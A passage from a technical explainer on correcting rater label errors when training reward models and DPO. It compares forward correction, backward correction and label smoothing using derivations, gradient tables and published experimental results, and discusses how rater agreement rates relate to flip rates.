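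The theorem requires the matrix to be correct and errors to depend only on the true label. It also applies to the whole distribution of labels rather than a finite sample, and assumes a model flexible enough to reproduce the true probabilities. A reward model is less flexible because it gives each answer a single score, but it can still reproduce those probabilities if the true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. In the earlier example with A, B and C, no set of scores fitted the recorded rates of 73%, 73% and 79%. With the matrix in the loss, score gaps of 2, 2 and 4 fit all three exactly. The reversal of A and D disappears for the same reason. However, if even careful raters' preferences don't fit one score per answer, the fit to clean labels and the corrected fit are both approximate, and they can differ because the correction changes how heavily each pair's misfit counts.

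Patrini and colleagues tested the correction on labels they had corrupted themselves, so they knew the matrix. Their experiment closest to good/bad labels used film reviews with two possible sentiments. When 40% of the reviews with one sentiment and 5% of those with the other were mislabelled, accuracy fell from 87% to 58% without correction, but only to 81% with it. At those error rates, an uncorrected classifier predicts the first sentiment only when that sentiment's true probability is above 82%. The correction moves this threshold back to 50%, which probably accounts for much of the gain.

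When pairs are in random order, both labels flip at the same rate, so the errors don't shift the decision threshold and the correction has no shift to repair. With 10% of the labels flipped in both sentiment classes, the correction raised accuracy only from 84.6% to 85.3% in one network and made no real difference in another (85.2% without it, 85.0% with it). On a harder task, sorting images into 100 classes with 20% of the labels replaced at random, it raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. A developer who corrects preference pairs should therefore expect more improvement in the size of the reward gaps than in accuracy, although the experiments show some accuracy gains where the task is hard.

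### The Unbiased Reward Model loss

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive what they call the Unbiased Reward Model loss. They start from the shrunken gap d that the ordinary loss produces. With a = ε/(1 − ε), which is 0.25 for ε = 0.2, the earlier formula for d becomes

e^d = (e^Δ + a) / (1 + a·e^Δ).

The ordinary loss is correct for d, which describes the recorded labels, but the developer wants Δ. Wang and colleagues therefore keep the ordinary loss, −log σ(d), and substitute the expression for d, so that the network's own output becomes Δ:

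−log σ(d) = −log[e^d / (1 + e^d)] = −log{(e^Δ + a) / [(1 + a)(e^Δ + 1)]}.

The factor 1 + a does not depend on the scores, so they drop it. What remains is their loss:

−log[(e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1)].

To compare this with forward correction, write out the bracket in the corrected loss for pairs:

(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ) = [(1 − ε)e^Δ + ε] / (e^Δ + 1) = (1 − ε)(e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1).

The forward-corrected loss is thus the Unbiased Reward Model loss plus the constant −log(1 − ε), which is 0.22 for ε = 0.2. The constant changes neither the gradient nor the minimiser, so training with either loss is equivalent. The Unbiased Reward Model loss, published in 2026, is the Bradley–Terry version of a likelihood from the 1980s, and with ε = 0.05 it is the loss that Christiano and colleagues used. The gains over the ordinary loss in Wang and colleagues' experiments are therefore evidence about forward correction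 in general.

"Unbiased" refers to the fitted rewards. The corrected loss averaged over noisy labels has the same minimiser as the ordinary loss averaged over clean ones, but the two averages are not equal, as Patrini and colleagues stress about forward correction. Wang and colleagues also assume that careful raters would always prefer the better answer, which makes the ideal reward gap infinite. Their claim that the loss tolerates overestimated error rates depends on this assumption, though the derivation above does not.

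For DPO, they replace Δ by the difference between the two implicit rewards and leave the rest of the formula unchanged.

### Which pairs the corrected loss ignores

Differentiating the corrected loss shows how strongly each pair pulls on its gap:

(1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)σ(−Δ) / [ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)].

The gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the score gap Δ has magnitude σ(−Δ), which approaches 1 as the model's scores contradict the label more strongly. The table compares the ordinary and corrected losses for ε = 0.2. A negative gap means that the model scores the recorded loser higher.

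| Gap Δ | Chance that the label is right, before seeing it: σ(Δ) | After seeing it: w | Ordinary pull | Corrected pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.995 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.967 | 0.119 | 0.086 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| −0.69 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.351 | 0.881 | 0.232 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.068 | 0.982 | 0.050 |
| −6 | 0.0025 | 0.0098 | 0.998 | 0.007 |

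At a gap of −6 the ordinary pull is 0.998 and the corrected pull is 0.007, about 136 times weaker. Given the current scores, such a label is far more likely to be a rater's mistake than a true preference, so it hardly changes the fit. Wang and colleagues show that the pull peaks at Δ = ½ log a, where its strength is (1 − √a)/(1 + √a). For ε = 0.2 the peak is 1/3, at a gap of −0.69. They also offer a version of the loss multiplied by the inverse of the peak, here 3, so developers can keep their usual learning rate.

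Label smoothing, which puts weight 1 − ε on the recorded preference and ε on its reverse, lacks this property. At a gap of −6, the gradient of the smoothed loss still has magnitude 0.80. Label smoothing averages two log losses, while forward correction averages two probabilities and then takes the logarithm. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) points out that the smoothed loss is an upper bound on the forward-corrected loss.

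The benefit of weak pulls is clearest when raters make mistakes on easy pairs. Luo and colleagues simulated preferences from a reward that is a weighted sum of features, then flipped labels only on pairs whose true rewards differed by at least 3.5. The angle between the fitted and true weights was 0.150 with the ordinary loss and 0.093 with the likelihood from Copas's model, close to the 0.078 from unflipped labels. When they flipped 10% to 40% of all labels at random, the correction hardly changed the angle (0.374 against 0.383), but it cut the overall error in the weights from 0.632 to 0.385 of their true size. As with the film reviews, random errors mainly distorted the scale of the rewards, and the correction mainly repaired that scale.

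Those figures somewhat favour the correction because Luo and colleagues tuned every method on clean validation data. On labels with no flips, the corrected likelihood, which still assumed a positive flip rate, had an error of 0.311, compared with 0.162 for the ordinary loss.

A loss that gives little weight to suspected mistakes can also give little weight to correct labels that the model hasn't yet learned from, because the weight w depends on the current scores, which may be wrong. Suppose a reward model has learned to favour long answers and scores a padded answer 6 points above a concise one, when the concise answer should be 6 points ahead. About 80% of raters record the concise answer as better. Averaged over all the raters' labels, the gradient on the score gap has size 0.80 under the ordinary loss and 0.0055 under the corrected loss. Both gradients move the gap in the right direction,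 but learning is about 145 times slower under the corrected loss, and training may end before the model has corrected its mistake.

Another drawback is that the corrected loss is not convex. To the left of the point where its gradient is steepest, the gradient shrinks as the reward gap contradicts the label more strongly, so the loss curve is concave there and flattens out. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the corrected loss can have several valleys when data are limited, whereas the ordinary loss has only one. Consider a model with one weight θ and two conflicting recorded preferences, one with a gap of θ and the other with a gap of −10θ. With ε = 0.2, the corrected loss has a valley near θ = −0.3 and a hill near 0.5, beyond which it keeps falling as θ grows. An optimiser that starts at θ = 0 settles in the valley. One that starts at θ = 1 keeps increasing θ and ends up treating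 the second label as a mistake.

These false minima disappear with unlimited data if the rewards are a weighted sum of features, the Bradley–Terry model holds and ε is correct. Moving all the weights in a straight line towards their true values brings every pair's reward gap closer to its true value, which lowers that pair's expected loss. So there is always a downhill path, although it may be nearly flat. This guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, but their loss isn't convex in the parameters even without the correction, so the flat regions are probably the greater problem for them.

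How much this matters depends on where training starts. DPO begins with the language model equal to its reference model, so every gap is 0 and every pair pulls with a strength of 0.3 when ε = 0.2. A reward model with a newly added scoring layer usually starts with small gaps too. The danger is greater when a developer continues training a reward model that already has strong wrong preferences. Patrini and colleagues suggest that a network trained with the ordinary loss can help to initialise the corrected one, and Luo and colleagues start their method from an ordinary DPO fit.

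Such a first fit should probably be short. A large network can memorise single labels, and the corrected loss does not prevent this, because the loss on any one pair keeps falling as its gap grows in the recorded direction. Once the network has memorised a wrong label with a gap of 6, w is 0.999, so the label looks almost certainly right. The correction can detect a wrong label only if other pairs with similar answers keep the gap from following it. The corrected loss makes this easier because the other pairs have less to outweigh. Raising a wrong label's gap from −6 to 6 lowers the corrected loss by only 1.4, compared with 6 for the ordinary loss.

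## Backward correction: a loss in which errors cancel on average

Forward correction adjusts the model's predictions, while backward correction adjusts the loss so that its average over the labels a rater might record equals the ordinary loss on the true label. The developer can then estimate, from noisy labels alone, how well any fixed set of scores fits the true labels. But the corrected loss can fall below zero, and a flexible network can keep lowering it without fitting the true labels any better.

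### Solving for the corrected losses

For good/bad labels, let ℓ_good and ℓ_bad be the ordinary losses for a good and a bad mark. Backward correction replaces them with L_good and L_bad. Averaged over the marks that a truly good answer might get, the corrected loss should be ℓ_good. The same reasoning for a truly bad answer gives a second equation:

(1 − μ)L_good + μL_bad = ℓ_good

νL_good + (1 − ν)L_bad = ℓ_bad

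The coefficients are the rows of the misclassification matrix, so solving the system means multiplying the ordinary losses by the inverse of that matrix:

**L_good = [(1 − ν)ℓ_good − μℓ_bad] / (1 − μ − ν)**

**L_bad = [(1 − μ)ℓ_bad − νℓ_good] / (1 − μ − ν)**

With μ = 0.10 and ν = 0.20, L_good is 1.14ℓ_good − 0.14ℓ_bad and L_bad is 1.29ℓ_bad − 0.29ℓ_good. If the 600 truly good answers from the earlier table all have the same score, the 540 marked good contribute 617ℓ_good − 77ℓ_bad, and the 60 marked bad contribute 77ℓ_bad − 17ℓ_good. The ℓ_bad terms cancel, and the total is 600ℓ_good, the same as 600 correct marks would give.

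The negative terms are easiest to interpret in the heart emoji example, where satisfied users leave a heart 10% of the time and dissatisfied users never do. There L_good is 10ℓ_good − 9ℓ_bad, and L_bad is the ordinary loss, ℓ_bad. Each heart stands for ten satisfied users, nine of whom left no heart and were labeled bad, so the correction adds ten good labels and removes nine bad ones.

Natarajan and colleagues derived these formulas in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013) for binary labels with a different error rate for each class. They credit Stempfel and Ralaivola with an earlier version for the hinge loss. Patrini and colleagues extended the method to any number of classes and named it backward correction, because applying the inverse matrix goes one step back through the process that produced the errors.

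The same algebra works for other losses, including the count of wrong predictions, so it can also correct validation accuracy. Suppose a reward model agrees with 68% of held-out preference labels, and the flip rate is 0.2. If the raters' errors are unrelated to the model's, the model's estimated agreement with the true labels is (0.68 − 0.2)/0.6 = 80%. With 1,000 held-out pairs, this estimate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for an estimate from clean labels.

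### Preference pairs and robust DPO

For a preference pair, let ℓ(Δ) = −log σ(Δ) be the ordinary loss, where Δ is again the recorded winner's score minus the recorded loser's. With a single flip rate, the backward-corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)ℓ(Δ) − εℓ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε).

The logistic loss has the convenient property that ℓ(−Δ) = ℓ(Δ) + Δ. Substituting this gives a much simpler form:

**ℓ(Δ) − εΔ / (1 − 2ε).**

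Backward correction therefore subtracts a straight line from the ordinary loss. When ε = 0.2, the line is Δ/3. At a gap of 2, the corrected loss is −0.54 for a correct label and 2.79 for a reversed one. The average of these, weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, is 0.13, which is the ordinary loss on the true label.

The corrected loss stays convex in the reward gap because subtracting a line from a curve doesn't change its curvature. Natarajan and colleagues prove that convexity is preserved for every convex loss with the same curvature for both labels, a condition the logistic loss meets but the hinge loss doesn't. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, backward correction therefore creates no local minima that aren't global, whereas forward correction can.

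Chowdhury and colleagues apply this loss to DPO and call the result robust DPO. They also prove a bound on its error. With d features and n preference pairs, the error in the fitted weights is at most of order

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n).

The result assumes that ε is known, that true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the language model is log-linear, meaning its answer probabilities depend on a weighted sum of features. The weights and features must be bounded, and the answers in the data must vary enough to distinguish the effect of every feature. For neural networks, the bound has an extra term that more data doesn't remove.

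The bound implies that a noisy dataset must be 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as large as a clean one to give the same guarantee. This factor is 2.8 for ε = 0.2 and 25 for ε = 0.4. The factor of 2.8 matches the information loss calculated earlier for gaps near zero, but the loss for large gaps was much greater. The two results are compatible because the theorem compares upper bounds on the errors, not the actual errors, and both bounds use the flattest part of the logistic curve.

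In their main experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They took the true preferences from a sentiment classifier and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with label smoothing and 0.99 with robust DPO, which matched ordinary DPO trained on clean labels. When they trained separate reward models and then optimised the language model against them, the average reward was 0.78 without correction, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with backward correction.

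This test suits the backward loss because the response the classifier scored higher was always the true winner, so the ideal reward gap was infinite and the loss could not widen the gaps too far. On Anthropic's dialogue data, where the flip rate is unknown, 0.1 worked best of the four values that Chowdhury and colleagues tried. With the Llama-2-7B model, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for label smoothing. They did not test forward correction.

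### Label smoothing moves the gaps the other way

Label smoothing uses the weights 1 − ε and ε, both positive. The same property of the logistic loss turns it into

(1 − ε)ℓ(Δ) + εℓ(−Δ) = **ℓ(Δ) + εΔ.**

Smoothing adds a term linear in the reward gap to the ordinary loss, whereas backward correction subtracts one. Smoothing therefore further shrinks reward gaps that the raters' errors have already shrunk. If the recorded preference rate is q, the smoothed loss fits a rate of ε + (1 − 2ε)q, which applies the misclassification matrix a second time. Backward correction fits (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which reverses the first application. With many labels for one pair, a true gap of 2 and ε = 0.2, the fitted gap is 0.99 under the ordinary loss, 0.56 with smoothing and 2 with backward correction.

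Label smoothing is nonetheless related to forward correction, since its loss is an upper bound on the forward loss. The bound follows from Jensen's inequality, because the negative logarithm is convex:

−log[(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ)] ≤ −(1 − ε)log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ).

Both sides equal 0.69 at a gap of 0. At a gap of −6, the forward loss is 1.60 and the smoothed loss is 4.80. Minimising this upper bound is a poor substitute for minimising the forward loss, because it gives a fitted gap of 0.56 instead of 2.

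Smoothing can still help by limiting overfitting. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on the 10% of a dataset with the strongest preferences, as measured by ten earlier reward models. With ordinary labels, the training loss quickly approached zero and the model learned surface patterns. Softened labels kept the loss above zero and improved performance considerably.

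Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, treat the two methods as one by allowing the smoothing weight to be negative. If the best weight for the reverse label would be s on clean data, then the best weight on noisy data is

(s − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

When s = 0, this is exactly backward correction. If some smoothing would help even on clean data, say s = 0.1, the best weight is 0.06 for ε = 0.05 but −0.17 for ε = 0.2. In their experiments on standard classification datasets, the best weight also changes from positive to negative as the error rate rises. A developer who chooses label smoothing because the labels are very noisy is therefore moving the weight in the wrong direction, at least for the scale of the rewards.

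### A pull that never fades

The subtracted line gives every pair a constant extra pull of ε/(1 − 2ε) towards the recorded preference. The table compares the four losses for ε = 0.2. A positive number means the loss widens the gap in the recorded direction, and a negative number means it narrows the gap.

| Gap Δ | Ordinary | Smoothed | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.002 | −0.198 | 0.002 | 0.336 |
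| 2 | 0.119 | −0.081 | 0.086 | 0.453 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.833 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.681 | 0.232 | 1.214 |
| −6 | 0.998 | 0.798 | 0.007 | 1.331 |

Under backward correction, the pull never drops below 1/3, even when the scores already agree strongly with the label. The loss also has no lower limit, falling from −2 at a gap of 6 to −10 at a gap of 30. When a pair has many labels, the conflicting ones stop the gap from growing. At a true gap of 2, for example, 73% of labels pull the gap up with strength 0.45 and 27% pull it down with strength 1.21, so the effects cancel.

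Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so errors can cancel only across similar pairs. A network that memorises individual labels prevents this cancellation and can widen every reward gap without limit, including the gaps with wrong labels. Repeated ratings don't always prevent this. If 21 of 25 raters prefer A and the assumed error rate is 20%, backward correction fits the model to a preference rate of (0.84 − 0.2)/0.6 = 107%, which no finite gap can match. Forward correction also widens the gap in this case, but its gradient shrinks towards zero as the gap grows.

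*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) analyses memorisation when items have few labels. It proves that there is a substantial chance that most of such an item's labels are wrong, and that memorising the corrected label generalises worse when they are. Label smoothing does better than correction in that case because it limits the reward gap between the two responses. With ε = 0.2, training stops widening the gap at 1.39, even if the label is wrong. Smoothing does worse than correction when most of an item's labels are right.

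The guarantees for backward correction do not cover this kind of memorisation. Natarajan and colleagues bound the extra loss by a term proportional to the model's Rademacher complexity divided by 1 − μ − ν. Rademacher complexity measures how well the model can fit labels assigned by coin toss, so the bound guarantees almost nothing for a network that can fit any labels.

Backward correction also has a high variance. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate the variance of the loss before the division by 1 − 2ε. Dividing by the square of that factor gives

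ε(1 − ε)Δ² / (1 − 2ε)²

for the logistic loss. At a gap of 2 the standard deviation is 1.3 with ε = 0.2 and 4.9 with ε = 0.4, while the average loss on a true label for the better answer is only 0.13.

Forward correction uses the data more efficiently than backward correction because it is a maximum-likelihood method. For example, suppose a model has a single weight, and the true gap is 1 for half the pairs and 4 for the other half. With ε = 0.2 and plenty of data, backward correction needs about 2.5 times as many labels to estimate the weight equally precisely. This is because a reversed label on a pair with a gap of 4 produces a gradient (with respect to the gap) of size 1.32 under backward correction, but only 0.05 under forward correction.

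### Limiting the damage

The simplest remedy is to stop training early, when the corrected loss on held-out pairs begins to rise. Penalising large weights or large reward gaps also helps, since any penalty that grows faster than the gap eventually outweighs a constant pull towards larger gaps. Apart from sampling error, the average backward loss of a fixed model equals its average loss on true labels, which can't be negative. An average well below zero on the training data therefore suggests that the network is fitting the raters' errors. *Label Noise* (2023) takes a related approach, deriving bounds on the training loss to limit overfitting.

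Another option is to replace negative losses with zero. Han, Niu and colleagues (2018) propose this non-negative version of backward correction in *Pumpout* because flexible networks drive the corrected loss below zero and overfit. They go further by reversing the gradient on items with a negative loss, scaled down by a factor chosen on validation data, so that the network unlearns what it has memorised.

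Applying the floor to each pair separately seriously distorts large gaps in a reward model. With ε = 0.2, the loss of a single pair reaches zero at a gap of 0.97. Beyond that point, correct labels no longer increase the fitted gap, while reversed labels still reduce it. Even with unlimited labels for each pair, the model therefore fits every true gap above 0.97 as 0.97, including gaps as different as 2 and 4. A floor under the average loss of a large batch would avoid most of this distortion, because individual losses could still be negative.

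Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing the misclassification matrix with the identity matrix before inverting it. For preference pairs, this means assuming a lower flip rate. An equal mixture lowers ε from 0.2 to 0.1 and reduces the constant pull from 0.33 to 0.125. But it corrects only part of the shrinkage, so a true gap of 2 comes out as 1.30. The loss still has no lower limit.

### In what sense forward correction is biased

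Chowdhury and colleagues object that forward correction and label smoothing both bias the DPO loss, by which they mean that the average loss on noisy labels differs from the loss on true labels. This is correct, but it doesn't imply that the fitted rewards are biased.

For one pair with a true gap of 2, ε = 0.2 and unlimited labels, the ordinary loss on clean labels is lowest at a gap of 2, where it averages 0.37. Backward correction on noisy labels gives the same curve. The forward loss is also lowest at a gap of 2, but it averages 0.58 there, so it is a biased estimate of the clean loss but does not bias the rewards. The smoothed loss is lowest at a gap of 0.56, so smoothing does bias the rewards.

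Chowdhury and colleagues also point out that the log-odds of the recorded preference differ from those of the true preference. Forward correction already accounts for this difference when it converts the predictions. Only the minimiser of the loss matters when training a reward model. Unbiasedness is more useful for validation, where the developer wants to know the clean loss of a fixed model.

### Forward and backward correction in experiments

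In early tests by Patrini and colleagues on film reviews, backward correction performed about as well as forward correction. When errors were mainly in one class, it did slightly better with one network and slightly worse with the other.

Forward correction did better than backward correction on images. On the task with 100 classes, forward correction raised accuracy from 58% to 64%, while backward correction lowered it to 55%. The gap was much smaller on a million clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors, where accuracy was 68.9% without correction, 69.1% with backward correction and 69.8% with forward correction.

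*Skeptical Deep Learning with Distribution Correction* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2018) explains why backward correction performs worse than forward correction. Forward correction can discount a label that the model's current prediction makes implausible, whereas backward correction uses the same weights for every pair. This explanation is more convincing for preference pairs than the two that Patrini and colleagues suspect, which are that matrix inversion causes numerical trouble and that the correction changes the loss, particularly its curvature, in a way that hinders optimisation. With ε = 0.2, the inverse of the two-by-two matrix contains only the moderate numbers 1.33 and −0.33, and backward correction leaves the curvature of the logistic loss unchanged.

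The most relevant evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who compared their version of the forward loss with the ordinary, smoothed and backward losses on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues (HH) and on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR). In each test a language model generated 20 answers, the reward model selected one, and GPT-5 compared it with the language model's default output. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the selected answer won.

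| Model and data | Injected flips | Ordinary | Smoothed | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HH | 0% | 80.0 | 80.7 | 79.9 | 81.4 |
| | 20% | 78.3 | 76.1 | 78.3 | 78.9 |
| | 40% | 69.7 | 70.1 | 72.4 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | 0% | 79.4 | 80.8 | 77.3 | 82.8 |
| | 20% | 76.4 | 76.5 | 77.7 | 83.2 |
| | 40% | 69.1 | 69.9 | 68.6 | 77.5 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, HH | 0% | 63.4 | 64.2 | 65.7 | 67.6 |
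| | 20% | 55.5 | 56.0 | 62.5 | 61.8 |
| | 40% | 43.9 | 46.2 | 52.1 | 58.2 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR | 0% | 81.3 | 80.4 | 76.8 | 81.5 |
| | 20% | 76.2 | 76.6 | 73.6 | 80.0 |
| | 40% | 63.3 | 66.4 | 64.7 | 71.6 |

Forward correction beat backward correction in 11 of the 12 settings and the ordinary loss in all 12. Some of the differences are small enough to be sampling noise, since a win rate of 75% on 1,000 test prompts has a standard error of 1.4 points. But at 40% injected flips, the average win rate was 61.5% with the ordinary loss, 64.5% with backward correction and 70.0% with forward correction.

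Picking the best of 20 answers depends only on their ranking, so restoring the scale of the rewards can't explain these gains. A more likely explanation is that forward correction reduces the network's tendency to memorise wrong labels during its three passes through the data. Backward correction lacks this protection, and its results were inconsistent. On UltraFeedback, without injected flips, it lowered the win rate from 68.9% to 63.6% with Llama-3.1-8B but raised it from 54.3% to 63.9% with Qwen-3-8B. Forward correction reached 72.5% with Llama and 64.6% with Qwen.

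Wang and colleagues also made flips more common on pairs with similar scores. At an average flip rate of 40%, the win rate was 46.0% with the ordinary loss, 48.2% with backward correction and 54.6% with forward correction. In an ablation by Pan and colleagues, who let the error rates vary between answers, backward correction did better than forward correction.

In DPO, backward correction came much closer to forward correction. With Llama-3.2-3B, the average win rate was 71.4% for ordinary DPO, 84.7% for robust DPO (the backward version) and 85.9% for the forward version. Part of the gain over ordinary DPO may have little to do with rater errors, because IPO, which uses a squared loss and assumes no flip rate, reached 81.8%.

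Wang and colleagues tuned the flip rate separately for each method and noise level, so these results show what each loss can achieve with a well-chosen rate. The candidate values also differed between methods, with ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 for smoothing and backward correction, and a = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 (flip rates of 0.29, 0.38 and 0.44) for forward correction.

That difference may have favoured forward correction because, as Wang and colleagues emphasise, the original datasets already contained an unknown number of errors. They cite 20% to 40% as typical for real preference data. If 25% of the original labels were wrong, the total flip rates after injection would be 25%, 35% and 45%. Each of these rates is within four percentage points of a value tried for forward correction, but five points from the nearest value tried for backward correction.

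## Telling rater mistakes from close calls and disagreement

Both corrections need a flip rate. Developers often judge it from how often raters agree, though two raters can disagree without either having made a mistake. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025), for example, cites agreement rates of 60% to 70% as a sign that raters are biased and uncertain. Unlike a medical test result, a preference label often has no fact that makes it right or wrong, so a developer must first decide what would count as a mistake.

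### What makes a label wrong

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to a legal question. Answer A is short and correct, while B is more thorough but misstates a deadline. Sixty raters record A. Of the 40 who record B, 5 meant to choose A but clicked the wrong button, 25 did not notice the error, and 10 noticed it but still found B more useful.

| What counts as an error | Wrong labels | Preference for A after correction |
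|---|---|---|
| A slip against the rater's own view | 5% | 65% |
| A slip or a factual misjudgement | 30% | 90% |
| A departure from the majority, from an expert who prefers A, or from a guideline that puts accuracy first | 40% | 100% |

The labels are the same in every row, but in the first row the corrected model predicts what raters think, in the second what they would think if they knew the facts, and in the third what the chosen authority prefers.

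Guidelines can change within a project. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI asked labellers to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same label could follow the first guideline and break the second. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic told crowd workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred answers with links that didn't work. Such labels match the workers' views but break the instructions. If most raters miss the same falsehood, they will agree with each other, so high agreement doesn't rule out this kind of error.

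Experts are not always a better standard. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), hired labellers agreed with OpenAI's researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. If we treated one researcher's choice as correct, the labellers would have an error rate of 23% and the other researchers would have an error rate of 27%.

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) measured how much the definition of an error matters in another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators explained each of their labels. At least a month later, they reviewed all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. They upheld 89% of their own, which gives an error rate of 11%. A majority of the other annotators upheld only 83%, which gives an error rate of 17%. Both rates are probably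 higher than usual because earlier annotators had disagreed about every item in the sample. The annotators also read each other's reasons before the review, so some may have changed their minds rather than noticed a mistake.

### Two readings of one agreement rate

Under the Bradley–Terry model, 27% of error-free labels will favor the worse answer when the reward gap Δ is 1. A developer who also includes these labels in the error rate ε counts them twice, once in σ(Δ) and once in the misclassification matrix.

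In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang and colleagues cite two agreement rates as evidence of incorrect and ambiguous labels. The first, 72.6%, comes from OpenAI's 2022 paper and describes the labellers who produced its training data. Suppose every pair has a definitely better answer, and raters miss it independently at rate ε. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

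(1 − ε)² + ε² = 0.726, which gives ε = 0.16.

Now suppose that raters never err and that every pair has the same gap Δ. Two raters then agree with probability σ(Δ)² + σ(−Δ)². This is the same equation with σ(−Δ) in place of ε, and it gives a gap of 1.63. When both sources are present, the agreement rate is

½ + ½(1 − 2ε)² × the average of tanh²(Δ/2),

where tanh(Δ/2) is another way to write 2σ(Δ) − 1. An agreement rate fixes only the product of the two factors. A flip rate of 0.05 with a gap of 1.93 also gives 72.6%, as does a flip rate of 0.10 with a gap of 2.45. Accuracy on held-out labels doesn't settle the matter, because a perfect model would match 84% of them under either of the two extreme readings.

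Mistaking close calls or disagreement for rater errors inflates the estimated gap between answers. If the raters made no errors and the developer corrects with ε = 0.164, a true gap of 0.5 becomes 0.76 and a gap of 1 becomes 1.69. A gap of 1.63 becomes infinite, because the correction attributes every vote for the worse answer to error.

The second figure, about 63%, comes from Anthropic's 2022 paper and is the rate at which its researchers agreed with its crowd workers on about 320 examples. The researchers suspected the sample was poor because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. However, Anthropic had left out comparisons in which the crowd worker expressed only the weakest preference, which should have raised agreement.

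If researchers and crowd workers are equally reliable about a definite truth, their 63% agreement implies a flip rate of ε = 0.25. If nobody errs, the same agreement implies a reward gap of 1.13. Treating the researchers' labels as the truth counts every disagreement as a crowd worker's error, which raises the crowd workers' flip rate to 0.37. If the researchers err 10% of the time, that rate is 0.34. The choice of assumption has a large effect on the rewards because correction stretches small gaps by a factor of 2.0 with ε = 0.25 and 3.8 with ε = 0.37.

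Newer studies report a wide range of rates. *TaP* (2025) found that AI raters agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the rate among three human annotators. However, the conversion assumes that raters make mistakes independently, and AI raters may make the same ones. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 of their own comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Differences of taste between people can't explain these reversals, but slips and close calls both can. Consistency was low when the rater had first called an answer only "slightly better", which suggests close calls.

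| Raters | Agreement | ε if every pair has a definite answer | Gap if nobody errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researchers and crowd workers | 63% | 0.25 | 1.13 |
| OpenAI researchers, hardest summaries | 65% | 0.23 | 1.23 |
| The same people after three days | 68% | 0.20 | 1.39 |
| OpenAI labellers who produced training data | 72.6% | 0.16 | 1.63 |
| OpenAI labellers who did not | 77.3% | 0.13 | 1.90 |
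| OpenAI researchers, easiest summaries | 80% | 0.11 | 2.06 |
| AI raters | 90% | 0.05 | 2.89 |

The conversion for the three-day test is rough, because those raters could also answer "about the same".

If a constant flip rate caused all disagreement, agreement would be the same for hard and easy pairs. The two rows for summaries are evidence against that. If errors are independent and the flip rate is a constant ε, agreement can't exceed ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)², so 80% agreement on the easiest pairs means that ε is at most 0.11. When the researchers discussed the comparisons with each other, agreement rose to about 95%. They may have caught slips or persuaded each other.

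Some simulations model close calls and mistakes separately. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, uses one parameter for how randomly its simulated raters choose and another for how often a mistake then flips their choice. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) uses the same model with flip rates of up to 20%, but most of its simulated raters have "error rates" of 15% to 40% because those rates also include random choices between close options. Using these error rates as ε would count the random choices twice.

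*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats random choice as corruption. Its "stochastic noise model" draws labels with probability σ(Δ/τ), where σ is the logistic function, Δ is the difference in true reward and τ is a temperature. At τ = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model, so there are no errors to correct. Even then, on one simulated robot, the paper's method earned 92% of the return available with the true reward, compared with 79% for the ordinary loss. The gain must come from something other than correcting errors, perhaps regularisation or chance.

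Zhang, Jing and colleagues filter out both apparently wrong labels and pairs whose responses people find hard to tell apart. Training on the remaining pairs produced a better language model than training on the full dataset. OpenAI's summarisation researchers, by contrast, found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but that including them still produced more accurate reward models than leaving them out. A close call carries information, since an even split of votes shows that the responses are similar in quality.

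### Reading the flip rate from easy pairs

As the reward gap grows, close calls disappear but slips do not, so very easy pairs reveal the ceiling of 1 − ε.

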